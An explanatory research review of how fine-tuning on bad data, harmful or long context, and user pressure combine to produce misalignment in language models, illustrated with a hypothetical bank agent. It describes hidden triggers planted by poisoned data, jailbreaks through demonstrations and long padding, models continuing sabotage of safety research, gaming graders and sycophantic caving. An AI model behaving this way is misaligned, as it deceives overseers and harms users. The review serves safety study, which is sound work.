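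Calculating the interaction contrast also requires the untuned model's rate under the same prompt, which was 0% for GPT-4o. At the 20% mix, the contrast is at least (22.3 − 0.4) − (0 − 0) = 21.9 percentage points, and it would be larger if the untuned model ever gave a misaligned answer without the prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) recommends the same kind of correction, because a prompt that makes any model misbehave is not evidence of a hidden trigger. The contrast for GPT-4.1 is unknown because no rate is available for the untuned model under this prompt.

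The result is less decisive in log-odds. The prompt multiplied the fine-tuned GPT-4o's odds of a misaligned answer by at least 70. If it did the same to the untuned model, the untuned rate might be 0.0014% without the prompt and 0.1% with it. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 800 answers would contain no misaligned ones about 45% of the time. Finding none in the untuned model is therefore compatible with effects that add in log-odds. Even so, a developer who had tested the training and the prompt separately would have missed a failure rate of 22%.

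The code-like prompt also makes the input longer, which may itself affect the results. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the standard questions substantially shifts the measured misalignment of Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Testing a system prompt of the same length but unrelated to code would help separate the effect of length from the effect of code-like content.

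### Poisonous fish recipes

The chat replies looked nothing like the code, so the models could easily tell good data from bad. For a harder test, the researchers trained the same two models on recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. The poisonous dishes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. Each of the eight standard questions also had a version with a fishing or maritime theme.

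GPT-4o trained on the 20% mix gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time to one planning a seafood dinner party. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these questions. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness hadn't fallen, so that test would not have detected the misalignment.

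In the main text, the researchers write that generic questions drew no misaligned answers at any share of poisonous recipes, but their appendix describes misalignment spilling over into generic questions as that share grows. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to generic questions at 20% and almost none at 10%, but GPT-4.1 already gave misaligned answers to several of them at 10%. The maritime theme therefore made misaligned answers more frequent in GPT-4.1, but they also occurred without it.

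The bank could face a similar problem if a few hundred of its support conversations show staff waiving identity checks. The fine-tuned model may do well on general safety questions but waive checks when its input is formatted like a support ticket.

### Benign training afterwards

A developer who discovers the problem late may try to remove it with further training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 first on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 benign chat examples. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the code-like format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times as many. Each condition had at most 2,400 answers, so the comparison is between roughly ten misaligned answers and one, and the ratio is very uncertain. The misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

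These figures can be explained without an interaction in log-odds. Before any benign training, evoking code raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%, which multiplied the odds by about seven. After benign training, it multiplied them by about ten. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure comes from Betley and colleagues, who used different coding cues. Still, benign training may have lowered the log-odds by about the same amount with and without the cue. The rate without the cue would then have become undetectable first simply because it started lower.

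*Conditional misalignment* cites a result by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave safety training on chat to models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The models then showed no misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained in some tests where they acted as agents.

Later training can even reverse the effect of earlier training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate at which the model chose misaligned actions from 45% to 51%. After both models went through the same safety and instruction training, the one trained on the extra documents chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained without them. Because the effect changed direction, no rescaling of the rates would make the effects of the two stages additive.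 One possible reason for the reversal is that a model trained on more examples of a bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, so later training can target it more easily.

### Inoculation prompting

Some developers use inoculation prompting, which leaves examples of bad behaviour unchanged but adds text to their prompts that requests or permits the behaviour. They remove this text when they deploy the model, hoping that it will connect the behaviour with the request and behave well without it. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, this cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in tests without the added text.

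An experiment with this method shows the clearest departure from additivity. The training data included 90 answers consistent with Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, among 3,000 harmless examples. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on this data ten times with a system prompt about taking on unexpected characters in role play. They then used the distinctive format to ask each model its name, and compared the answers with those of models trained on the same data without the prompt. The table shows how often the models answered "Hitler".

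| Training | No system prompt | Inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Without inoculation | 31% | 0% |
| With inoculation | At most 1% in seven of ten models | Nearly 100% |

The same prompt suppressed the persona in one group and brought it out nearly 100% of the time in the other. Because the effect reverses direction (a crossover), the interaction remains on any scale, and the difference is too large to be an artefact of rates close to zero. The nearly 100% figure excludes one of the ten models, in which inoculation had failed.

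Other prompts also brought the persona back, including one that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. Under the same playful prompt, models from some training runs were at 0% and others at 90%. A different inoculation prompt gave much better results, and only close paraphrases of it brought the persona back. A developer therefore can't predict from the method alone how far the effect will spread.

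In a related experiment, no condition had a result of zero, so the scales can be compared directly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, either with plain requests or with requests that said the code was for teaching. They then asked the standard questions with and without a classroom framing, and later repeated the experiment on a larger set of coding tasks.

| Requests in training | Standard questions | Classroom framing | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
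|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57.7% | 64.1% | 6.4 | 0.3 |
| For teaching | 0.2% | 8.0% | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Plain (repeat) | 35.8% | 43.9% | 8.1 | 0.3 |
| For teaching (repeat) | 0.6% | 7.3% | 6.7 | 2.6 |

In percentage points, the effects add almost exactly, with a contrast of +1.4 in the first experiment and −1.4 in the repeat. In log-odds, the classroom framing had about ten times as much effect on the models trained with teaching requests. These are averages over eight questions, and almost all the misaligned answers from the model trained with teaching requests came from three of them, so the exact log-odds are not very informative. But averaging alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference in both experiments.

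Training a model on its own replies instead of another model's sometimes weakens the trigger. In the teaching experiment, it nearly eliminated misalignment under the classroom framing. When the bad data was obviously wrong trivia answers, the misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6% in GPT-4.1 and, with a longer inoculation prompt, from 18.4% to 2.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1. It barely changed in Qwen3-32B, going from 16.1% to 15.1%. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

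### Clean data can strengthen a trigger

A larger share of bad data doesn't always do more harm. On one of the eight questions in the code experiment, in which the user offers to grant the model a wish, GPT-4o's misalignment under the code-like prompt peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. To check this, the researchers trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap. Part of the fall could come from the scoring, because the researchers excluded answers that were code. If models trained on more insecure code gave such answers to this question more often, the exclusions may have removed more misaligned answers.

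Another possible reason is that clean data shows a model which cue goes with the bad behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of an assistant gaming how its work was graded, all under an inoculation prompt. In other runs, they replaced some of these with the model's own honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. With only bad examples, 6.7% of replies to unrelated questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt. With 20% bad examples, 15.7% were. The model trained on 20% bad examples gave 4.5% under the ordinary prompt, and the untrained model gave 4.3% under the inoculation prompt. Fewer bad examples thus produced a stronger trigger, and none of these rates is too low for reliable log-odds.

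Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression. Suppose a model attributes the bad behaviour partly to the task, with weight t, and partly to the trigger, with weight g. Each bad example contains both and pulls t + g towards 1. Each clean example contains only the task and pulls t towards 0. Training also tends to keep the model close to its original state, which works like a extra examples that pull t towards 0 and c extra examples that pull g towards 0. The task is a much larger feature of the input than the trigger, so the model can learn it with a smaller change, and a is much smaller than c. The fitted weights minimise

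n_p·(t + g − 1)² + (a + q·n_c)·t² + c·g²,

where n_p is the number of bad examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean tasks match the bad ones, from 0 to 1. Setting the derivatives with respect to t and g to zero gives two equations:

n_p·(1 − t − g) = (a + q·n_c)·t

n_p·(1 − t − g) = c·g.

The right-hand sides must be equal, so t = c·g/(a + q·n_c). Substituting this into the second equation gives

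g = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)].

With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 bad examples alone gives g = 0.03. Nearly all of the learned behavior is then tied to the task, so a chat that contains only the trigger has little effect. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises g to 0.76. In a real experiment of this size, the bad examples were lists of numbers from a model instructed to answer in German, and the trigger was a user's name. Adding the clean examples raised the rate of German replies to that name from 0% to 72%.

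The regression doesn't explain some results, such as why enough bad examples can teach the trait without clean data. It also describes a different situation from the insecure code experiments, where bad data alone caused broad misalignment and clean data narrowed the range of prompts that brought it out.

Clean examples can also weaken a trigger if they contain it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) replaced up to half of the bad responses under an inoculation prompt with clean ones. Across six combinations of model and trait, the unwanted trait became weaker under that prompt roughly in proportion to the bad responses removed, though with half of them gone the prompt still brought out a substantial amount of the trait. The regression also predicts this proportional weakening. If a fraction f of the n_p examples containing both task and trigger still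 show the bad behaviour, g is multiplied by f.

The same paper's main method uses clean examples without the trigger. Dymkiewicz and colleagues took a clean 5% of the data, repeated it until it made up a quarter of training, and paired it with varied prompts that didn't ask for the trait. The trait then appeared much less often under unrelated prompts than after ordinary inoculation, but a direct request could still bring it out.

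### How context could control the effect of a weight update

A simple calculation shows how a change to a model's weights could act in one context and lie nearly idle in another. It is an illustration, not a finding of *Conditional misalignment*. As in the comparison with steering, a weight change ΔW adds ΔWh to a layer's output, and the activation h depends on the context. In the simplest case, a rank-one update, ΔW is the product of a column of numbers b and a row of numbers a, and the change in output is

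ΔWh = b(a·h).

The change is always in direction b, but its size depends on a·h, which measures how strongly the current activation h matches the pattern a. If a·h is 2 for a code-like prompt and 0.1 for an ordinary question, the same update has twenty times the effect on the code-like prompt.

Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer are −7 for both prompts before fine-tuning, a rate of 0.09%, and the update adds 2.5 times a·h. The log-odds rise to −6.75 for the ordinary question, a rate of 0.12%, and to −2 for the code-like prompt, a rate of 11.9%. Using the code-like prompt made no difference before training, and training barely changed the rate on the ordinary question, but together they raise the rate more than a hundredfold. A fixed steering vector can't produce this pattern at the layer where an experimenter adds it.

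Gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to produce such patterns. In its basic form, each training example changes a layer's weights by an error signal multiplied by that example's activation. The change affects a later input in proportion to how closely that input's activation matches the example's. Benign chat examples would therefore correct the model mainly on inputs that resemble chat, and could leave its responses to code-like prompts largely unchanged.

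Real fine-tuning changes many layers at once, and the nonlinear steps between them make its effects harder to describe. The researchers offer a looser account, in which fine-tuning shifts both a model's overall tendencies and tendencies tied to particular features of the prompt. Data mixing, later benign training and inoculation reduce the overall shift more reliably than the shift tied to prompt features.

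### Distance from the training data

If matching activations matter, misalignment should fade as prompts become less like the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), using 12 combinations of model and bad dataset. Before fine-tuning, they ran each model on the training prompts and averaged its activations at a middle layer. They then measured the angle between this average and the model's activations on each of 822 ordinary user requests, with a larger angle meaning the request was less like the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another model rated how evil the replies to those requests were, from 0 to 100.

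The fine-tuned models gave worse replies to requests that were closer to their training data. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, averaged −0.73 between a request's distance from that data and how evil the reply was. It was only −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning, so the close requests weren't simply the ones that invite bad answers from any model.

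The figure of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts a single reply. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 requests, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer that worked best for each model. In three of the four datasets, requests closer to the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a bad answer. The insecure code dataset didn't have this problem and still showed the pattern. The method is still useful to a developer because it needs only the original model and the training data. The bank could use it before fine-tuning to pick test prompts close to its own support conversations.

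These results also bear on a dispute over what emergent misalignment is. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that models trained on different bad datasets converge on one general direction of misalignment in their activations, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions). Li and colleagues found the same kind of agreement between advice datasets, with a similarity of 0.77 between bad medical and risky financial advice in Olmo-3.1-32B, but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04.

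They then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the one found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. This is one test on one model, but if the two models shared a single direction, both removals should have had a similar effect. The result is still consistent with a narrower claim, that datasets of similar form share a direction.

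Li and colleagues go further and reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. When a system prompt told the original models to be evil, distance from the insecure code hardly predicted their behaviour on average (a correlation of −0.08), though the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. When the context contained bad examples instead, the correlation was +0.43. This evidence counts against a persona that fine-tuning switches on equally in every context. It is consistent with a persona that particular contexts switch on, which is how the researchers who ran the insecure-code and fish-recipe experiments interpret their results.

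The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code with the same meaning, and training on it caused much less misalignment on the standard questions. Across all the datasets they rewrote, changing the form cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. The standard questions look like chat, so some of the misalignment may not have disappeared but may instead appear on prompts that look like code.

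Distance no longer predicts evil scores well when a question's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight standard questions, in 200 variations, and a question's average evil score could differ by more than 50 points between variations. Distance was almost unrelated to these differences, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12 in three models. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other requests had higher correlations, from 0.53 to 0.75, but a developer can fit it only after the model has produced bad replies.

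## Does harmful or long context act alone, or only with other cues?

A code-like prompt exposed misalignment in fine-tuned models but had no visible effect on the original GPT-4o. The effect of context can depend on other cues even in a model that hasn't been fine-tuned. The bank's agent has read about a few skipped approvals and hundreds of pages of harmless logs. Either could make it more likely to skip the next approval, depending on how the text reaches the model and what the user asks the model to do with it.

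### The same bad advice as demonstrations and as documents

Afonin and colleagues found that narrow bad examples in a prompt can lead a model to give bad answers to unrelated questions, so emergent misalignment doesn't require fine-tuning. Such prompts usually present the examples as questions an assistant has already answered, followed by a space for its next answer. The effect could therefore come from the harmful text or from the implicit cue to continue the pattern.

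Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, separated the effect of harmful content from that of its format. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports. In the demonstration form, each piece followed the user question it answered. In the document form, the same words appeared as excerpts to consult, without the questions. They repeated this with ten separate sets of eight and asked the model 64 questions after each set. Another model judged the answers, and incoherent ones counted as not misaligned.

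| Advice | Misaligned after demonstrations | Misaligned after documents | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 (19.8 to 41.1) |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 (22.0 to 41.6) |

All ten sets produced a gap in the same direction, although for finance its size ranged from 11 to 41 points. Some of the 64 questions touched on money, danger or health, where bad advice might carry over directly. On the other 35, the gaps were still 27.4 and 30.0 points. Human raters who didn't know which form the model had seen found nearly the same gaps in a sample of 320 answers.

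In a smaller experiment on the finance advice, the researchers changed the layout in steps and found that layout by itself did very little. When they kept the question-and-answer layout but labelled the pairs as negative examples, no answers were misaligned. With a plain log of the assistant's earlier answers, 3.9% of answers were misaligned, rising to 52.3% when the user asked the model to continue in the same style. Adding that request to the documents raised the rate from 0% to 68.0%.

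The same eight texts had a large effect as demonstrations and almost none as documents. This complicates the equation for context and steering, in which N is the number of examples. Anyone applying the equation to a real agent would first have to work out which passages the model treats as examples of its own behaviour.

### Harmful content and a request to continue

Liu and colleagues then ran a factorial experiment that varied whether the documents gave harmful or safe advice and whether the user asked the model to continue the documents' pattern. They added a third topic, false beliefs. Each cell of the table shows the share of 128 answers that were misaligned.

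| Topic | Safe, no request | Safe, request | Harmful, no request | Harmful, request | Interaction contrast in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.4% | 66.4 (55.5 to 76.6) |
| Sports | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 53.9% | 52.3 (39.8 to 64.1) |
| False beliefs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 32.8% | 32.0 (21.1 to 43.0) |

For finance, harmful content alone had no visible effect, and neither did the request alone. If these rates are exact, no change of scale can make the effects add, because equal rates stay equal on every scale. On any scale f that keeps rates in the same order, the contrast is

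[f(66.4%) − f(0%)] − [f(0%) − f(0%)] = f(66.4%) − f(0%),

which is above zero.

The true rates behind the three observed zeros may be small but not zero, however. Suppose the rate with neither factor were one in a million and each factor multiplied the odds by about 1,400. Either factor alone would then give a rate of 0.14%, and a sample of 128 would contain no misaligned answers about 84% of the time. Both together would give 66.4%, so the effects would add in log-odds. This explanation is statistically possible but not believable, because it would mean that asking a model to continue *careful* financial advice makes reckless answers 1,400 times as likely.

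A request to continue pushes the model towards whatever the documents contain, so it isn't a separate pressure towards bad behaviour in the way a steering vector is. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same table, since following advice is harmful only when the advice is. Another of their results supports this reading. In the finance condition, a written description of a reckless persona, with no examples, produced misaligned answers to 68.8% of questions, slightly more than the harmful documents with the request. The table is therefore strong evidence of an interaction but weak evidence of any special mechanism behind it. Liu and colleagues also found a direction in the activations of GPT-OSS-20B that tracked the combination of harmful content and request, but steering along it didn't produce coherent misalignment.

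In the first version of the experiment, the safe excerpts were only about half as long as the harmful ones, so Liu and colleagues rewrote the safe finance and sports excerpts to match the harmful ones to within two words. They then repeated the test on the 35 unrelated questions. Harmful content with the request gave 54.3% for both topics, and safe content with the request again gave 0%. The contrasts were 54.3 points for finance (40.0 to 68.6) and 52.9 for sports (38.6 to 67.1). The finance figure is lower than before because the questions were stricter.

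### Earlier answers and tool outputs

An agent's context also records where each piece of text came from, such as the model's own earlier messages or a tool like a search engine or database. Liu and colleagues put the same harmful answers in either the model's earlier messages or tool output, with and without a request to continue, and asked 35 new questions after each of three sets of advice.

| Model and topic | Assistant's messages, no request | Assistant's messages, request | Tool outputs, no request | Tool outputs, request |
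|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed the request to continue the harmful advice whether that advice appeared in its own messages or in tool outputs, while Grok followed it mainly when the advice appeared in its own messages. The request raised Grok's misalignment rate by 34.3 points more for its own messages than for tool outputs in finance (interval 14.3 to 61.0), and by 17.1 points more in sports (5.7 to 36.2). Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests, because the experiment had only three sets of advice and seven groups of related questions. Still, Grok's misalignment seems to have needed harmful content, a request to continue it, and a history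 in which Grok appeared to have written it, all together.

The bank could use this, because three approvals that the agent skipped itself are part of its own history and may well influence it more than three skipped approvals in a database log, which are tool output. Software that merges a long history into one summary would remove that distinction.

A history can also bring out behaviour without an explicit request, because an agent's task is to continue the work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests of four Claude models acting as research agents inside an AI company. None of them sabotaged the research unprompted, but three sometimes did when given task histories in which another model had already begun a sabotage attempt. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus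 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. All four models could tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they would in real use.

An additional cue can cancel the effect of the others. When Liu and colleagues placed an instruction to continue the harmful pattern inside the user's message, Gemini gave misaligned answers to between 40.0% and 56.2% of questions. Adding a system prompt that marked the material as untrusted evidence, with the user's message unchanged, reduced the rate to 0 out of 105 in all four conditions. The attacks were fixed, so an attacker who could adapt to the system prompt might do better.

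### Models that show no gap

Only some models showed a gap between demonstrations and documents. Grok 4.1 had gaps of 10.9 points for finance and 12.5 for false beliefs. Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 6.2 points for false beliefs and almost none for finance. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers with either demonstrations or documents.

The tests of those last three models had only 32 answers per condition. If a model's true rate of misaligned answers were 5%, a sample of that size would contain none about a fifth of the time. These models probably resist better than Gemini, but the tests could have missed a weak effect. Older open-weight models from the Qwen and Mistral families also showed no consistent gap, even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

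Adding examples didn't reliably increase misalignment, even in Gemini. The share of coherent answers that were misaligned was 40.6% after two finance examples, 39.7% after eight and 7.8% after 64, while refusals increased. In many-shot jailbreaks, by contrast, the effect grows with more examples. The sweep used a single set of examples, so the decline could come from the particular advice added or from the length of the prompt. Still, a developer who tested only the largest number of examples would have missed the higher misalignment rates with fewer.

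### Harmless padding and lost capability

Harmless text can also weaken refusals. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) added long, harmless passages on a related topic to 80 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the harmful help.

| Model | Success without padding | Success with padding | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | +1.5 |
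| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | +0.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | +0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | −0.1 |

Mistral's refusals kept getting rarer as the padding grew, and it tried to help with more of the harmful requests. It looks like an exception only because it succeeded with fewer. Shah and colleagues conclude that the long input reduced its ability to carry out the requests. A success rate mixes this ability (utility) with willingness to help (preference). Chance may also have contributed, since the 3.5-point drop in the success rate is only about three of the 80 requests.

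Shah and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of context length on safety depends on the topic of the padding and the position of the request, although they describe length itself as a primary driver of the loss of safety. Irrelevant padding had much less effect on Llama than padding on the same topic. Success also varied with the request's position in the text. When the request was in the middle, Qwen refused least often but also gave the fewest harmful answers, probably because it had lost track of the request.

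Long context affects agents even less consistently. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful and harmless tasks that required several tool calls, with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. When the padding was random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or by half according to its main text. GPT-5's rate stayed high throughout.

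Padding made GPT-4.1-nano refuse more often and Grok less often, but both also got worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on those tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so refusal rates alone don't show whether either model became safer. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the added refusals have causes other than safety training. They also found that some refusals came only after the agent's first tool calls, and that these late refusals became relatively more common in long contexts, especially for Grok. A late refusal does the bank little good if the agent has already moved half the records.

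### Harm that the model has to infer

Newer models often keep refusing openly harmful requests in long contexts. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests, each surrounded by up to 64,000 tokens of text from unrelated books. The context stated the request outright in one condition, while in the others the model had to infer the harmful purpose from several separate statements. The table gives the average share of answers that fully served the harmful purpose.

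| Padding | Harm stated openly | Harm implied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45% |
| 16,000 tokens | 4% | 57% |
| 64,000 tokens | 5% | 58% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that longer contexts widen the gap between requests with implied harm and requests with open harm, but this depends on measuring the change in percentage points. Padding raised the rate by 13 points when the harm was implied, from 45% to 58%, and by 5 points when it was open. In log-odds, the increase was larger for open requests. The rise from 45% to 58% is 0.5. The rate for open requests started at 0 out of 1,500 answers, which is hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 0.2%, and a rise from 0.2% to 5% is 3.3. So the results don't establish that implied harm makes a model more sensitive to length. A simpler explanation is that implied requests start near 50%, where a given change in log-odds moves the rate by more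 percentage points.

The averages also obscure large differences between models. Gemini 3 Flash accounted for more than half of the failures on open requests at 64,000 tokens. In GPT-OSS-120B, padding raised the failure rate for implied requests from about 9% to 60%, or by 2.8 in log-odds, and the rate for open requests from 0 to 2 in 100. If the true starting rate for open requests was 0.13%, their failure rate also rose by 2.8 in log-odds, and a sample of 100 would have shown no failures at that starting rate nearly 90% of the time. The effects of length and of hiding the harm could therefore simply add in log-odds for this model. Gemini 2.5 Flash became somewhat safer on implied requests with padding, though its failure rate was already very low.

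When Fu and colleagues hid harmless purposes in the same way, GPT-OSS-20B worked them out at least 95% of the time at every length, so lost capability doesn't explain the high failure rates here. In GPT-OSS-120B, 64,000 tokens of padding raised harmful answers to implied requests from 28% to 88% at the lowest reasoning setting and from 8% to 37% at the highest. These are rises of 2.9 and 1.9 in log-odds, so more reasoning before the answer lowered the starting rate and also seems to have reduced the effect of length.

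### System prompts and steering over long distances

Length can also affect one kind of protection and not another. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, compared several ways of protecting Qwen3.5-4B against jailbreak prompts. They tested a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, another summarising the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude, and a steering vector for refusal. They also trained small LoRA updates and variable steering vectors on synthetic documents showing an AI acting on those principles.

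In short prompts, system prompts worked about as well as the alternatives. Against one family of jailbreaks, the share of attacks the model resisted rose by 20.5 percentage points with the safety prompt, 43.2 points with the prompt containing Anthropic's principles and 34.4 points with the refusal vector. Lowet and Kurzeja then inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and the attack. The system prompts helped less as the padding grew, and eventually the model did worse with a system prompt than without one at the same padding length. Refusal steering and the trained updates remained effective.

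Padding also changed the behaviour of the unprotected model, which resisted 44.8% of attacks with no padding, 52.5% with 8,192 tokens and 35.9% with 65,536. Without this model as a baseline, a developer could mistake a general effect of length for a failure of the system prompt.

If the reversal is more than noise, it is a crossover, which no change of scale can remove. Steering kept working, as we would expect from the additive equation for context and steering, although that equation is about persona examples rather than harmless padding.

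Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that the model pays less attention to the system prompt as it gets further away, whereas steering acts at every token. That would explain why the prompt's benefit faded to nothing, but not why the prompt eventually did harm. The padding also increased both the total length of the context and the distance between the system prompt and the attack. Putting the book before the system prompt would lengthen the context without increasing that distance. Until someone tests this, it isn't clear whether repeating the instruction near the end of a long context would restore its effect.

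The padding test used one family of jailbreaks on a small model, which is another reason for caution about how far this extends. Like Qwen3.8-27B, that model mostly uses layers that carry forward a running state, so distance may matter more for it than for other models. The refusal vector also increased refusals of harmless requests by about 10 percentage points on one test.

The result is still relevant to the system prompt that stopped Gemini from continuing harmful advice, because Liu and colleagues tested that prompt only in short contexts. The bank's instruction never to skip an approval is probably at the very start of the agent's context, followed by six hours of logs. A test on short prompts could show that the instruction helps a lot, even if it no longer helps by the time the employee makes the fifth demand.

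## Does pressure from users and tasks add to training and context?

By the employee's fifth demand, the bank's agent is under pressure from the task as well as from the employee. The migration must finish before the branches open, and the approval system keeps timing out. A model can respond to user pressure by agreeing with the user, but task pressure gives it a reason to take a shortcut even if nobody asks for one.

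### A user's opinion at different stages of training

Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model giving way to a user who offers no new evidence. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tracked it across 741 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from 30 lines of open models. Each test began with a short first-person story, such as one about putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint had the same answer in its context. The user then replied with a neutral remark or one of 13 pressure lines, which included stated opinions, bare challenges and insults. The model then gave a second verdict.

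The neutral remark is an essential control, because models often drop the planted verdict without any pressure. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose sharply when the developers began mixing instruction data into pretraining. The table shows how often the model abandoned the planted verdict. (The 70% and 32% follow from the other reported figures.)

| OLMo-3 7B checkpoint | After a neutral remark | After an opposing opinion | Effect in points | Effect in log-odds |
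|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction data | 46% | 70% | 24 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 steps later | 32% | 91% | 59 | 3.1 |

The interaction contrast is 35 points. Training made the model hold its answer more firmly without pressure but less firmly under pressure. Because the effect reverses direction, the interaction would remain on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. A developer who tested only neutral conversations would have concluded that the new data made the model steadier.

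In these conversations with a planted answer, changing the user's opinion from "acceptable" to "wrong" raised the probability of a "wrong" verdict by 42 points before the instruction data and by 86 points afterwards. When the user gave the opinion in the first message, with no earlier verdict in the context, it moved the probability by about 67 points at both checkpoints. The new training stage thus changed the opinion's effect only when the context already held an answer. This is a rare measurement of training, context and user pressure acting together, but it comes from a single training run and from questions with two possible answers. Huang and Cai also note that several things change at once between checkpoints, so they can't tell which change was responsible.

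Other models became sycophantic at other stages of training. In Apertus 8B, an opposing opinion raised the rate of abandoned verdicts by 10 points at the end of pretraining and by 27 after supervised fine-tuning. K2-Horizon 3.7B already gave way to opposing opinions at its first available checkpoint. In most of these models, sycophancy appeared before the later training that rewards agreeable replies, which many researchers blame for it. That later training changed the effect by a median of 11 points, increasing it in some models and reducing it in others.

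Huang and Cai ran the same test on factual claims, using one base model and different models that several developers had trained from it. The table gives the effect of an opposing opinion, in percentage points, before and after that training.

| Base model | Released model | Base | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | Instruct | 39 | 50 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Think | 39 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Tülu-3 | 6 | 12 |
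| Llama-3.1 8B | Meta's Instruct | 6 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Hermes-3 | 6 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Tülu-3 | 20 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Meta's Instruct | 20 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Hermes-3 | 20 | 16 |

All three developers' training made the 8B model more sycophantic and the 70B model less sycophantic. The direction can also depend on the subject. OLMo's Instruct training raised the effect on factual claims but lowered it on the moral stories. These are differences between rates, and without the rates themselves we cannot tell how much of each change would remain if measured in log-odds.

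Averages also don't show which questions a model gives way on. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the chance that Hermes-3 8B would drop its verdict from 12% to 94%, or by 4.7 in log-odds. For Meta's Instruct model, trained from the same base, it raised the chance from 49% to 60%, or by 0.4. The researchers picked this story because the difference was unusually large, but the pattern is general. They listed the fifth of questions on which Tülu-3 70B gave way most. The same kind of list for the checkpoint just before its final training stage shared 90% of those questions, while the list for a different model with the same base shared 50%. A random list would share 20%. The bank therefore shouldn't use a list of risky questions from another customer's version of the same model.

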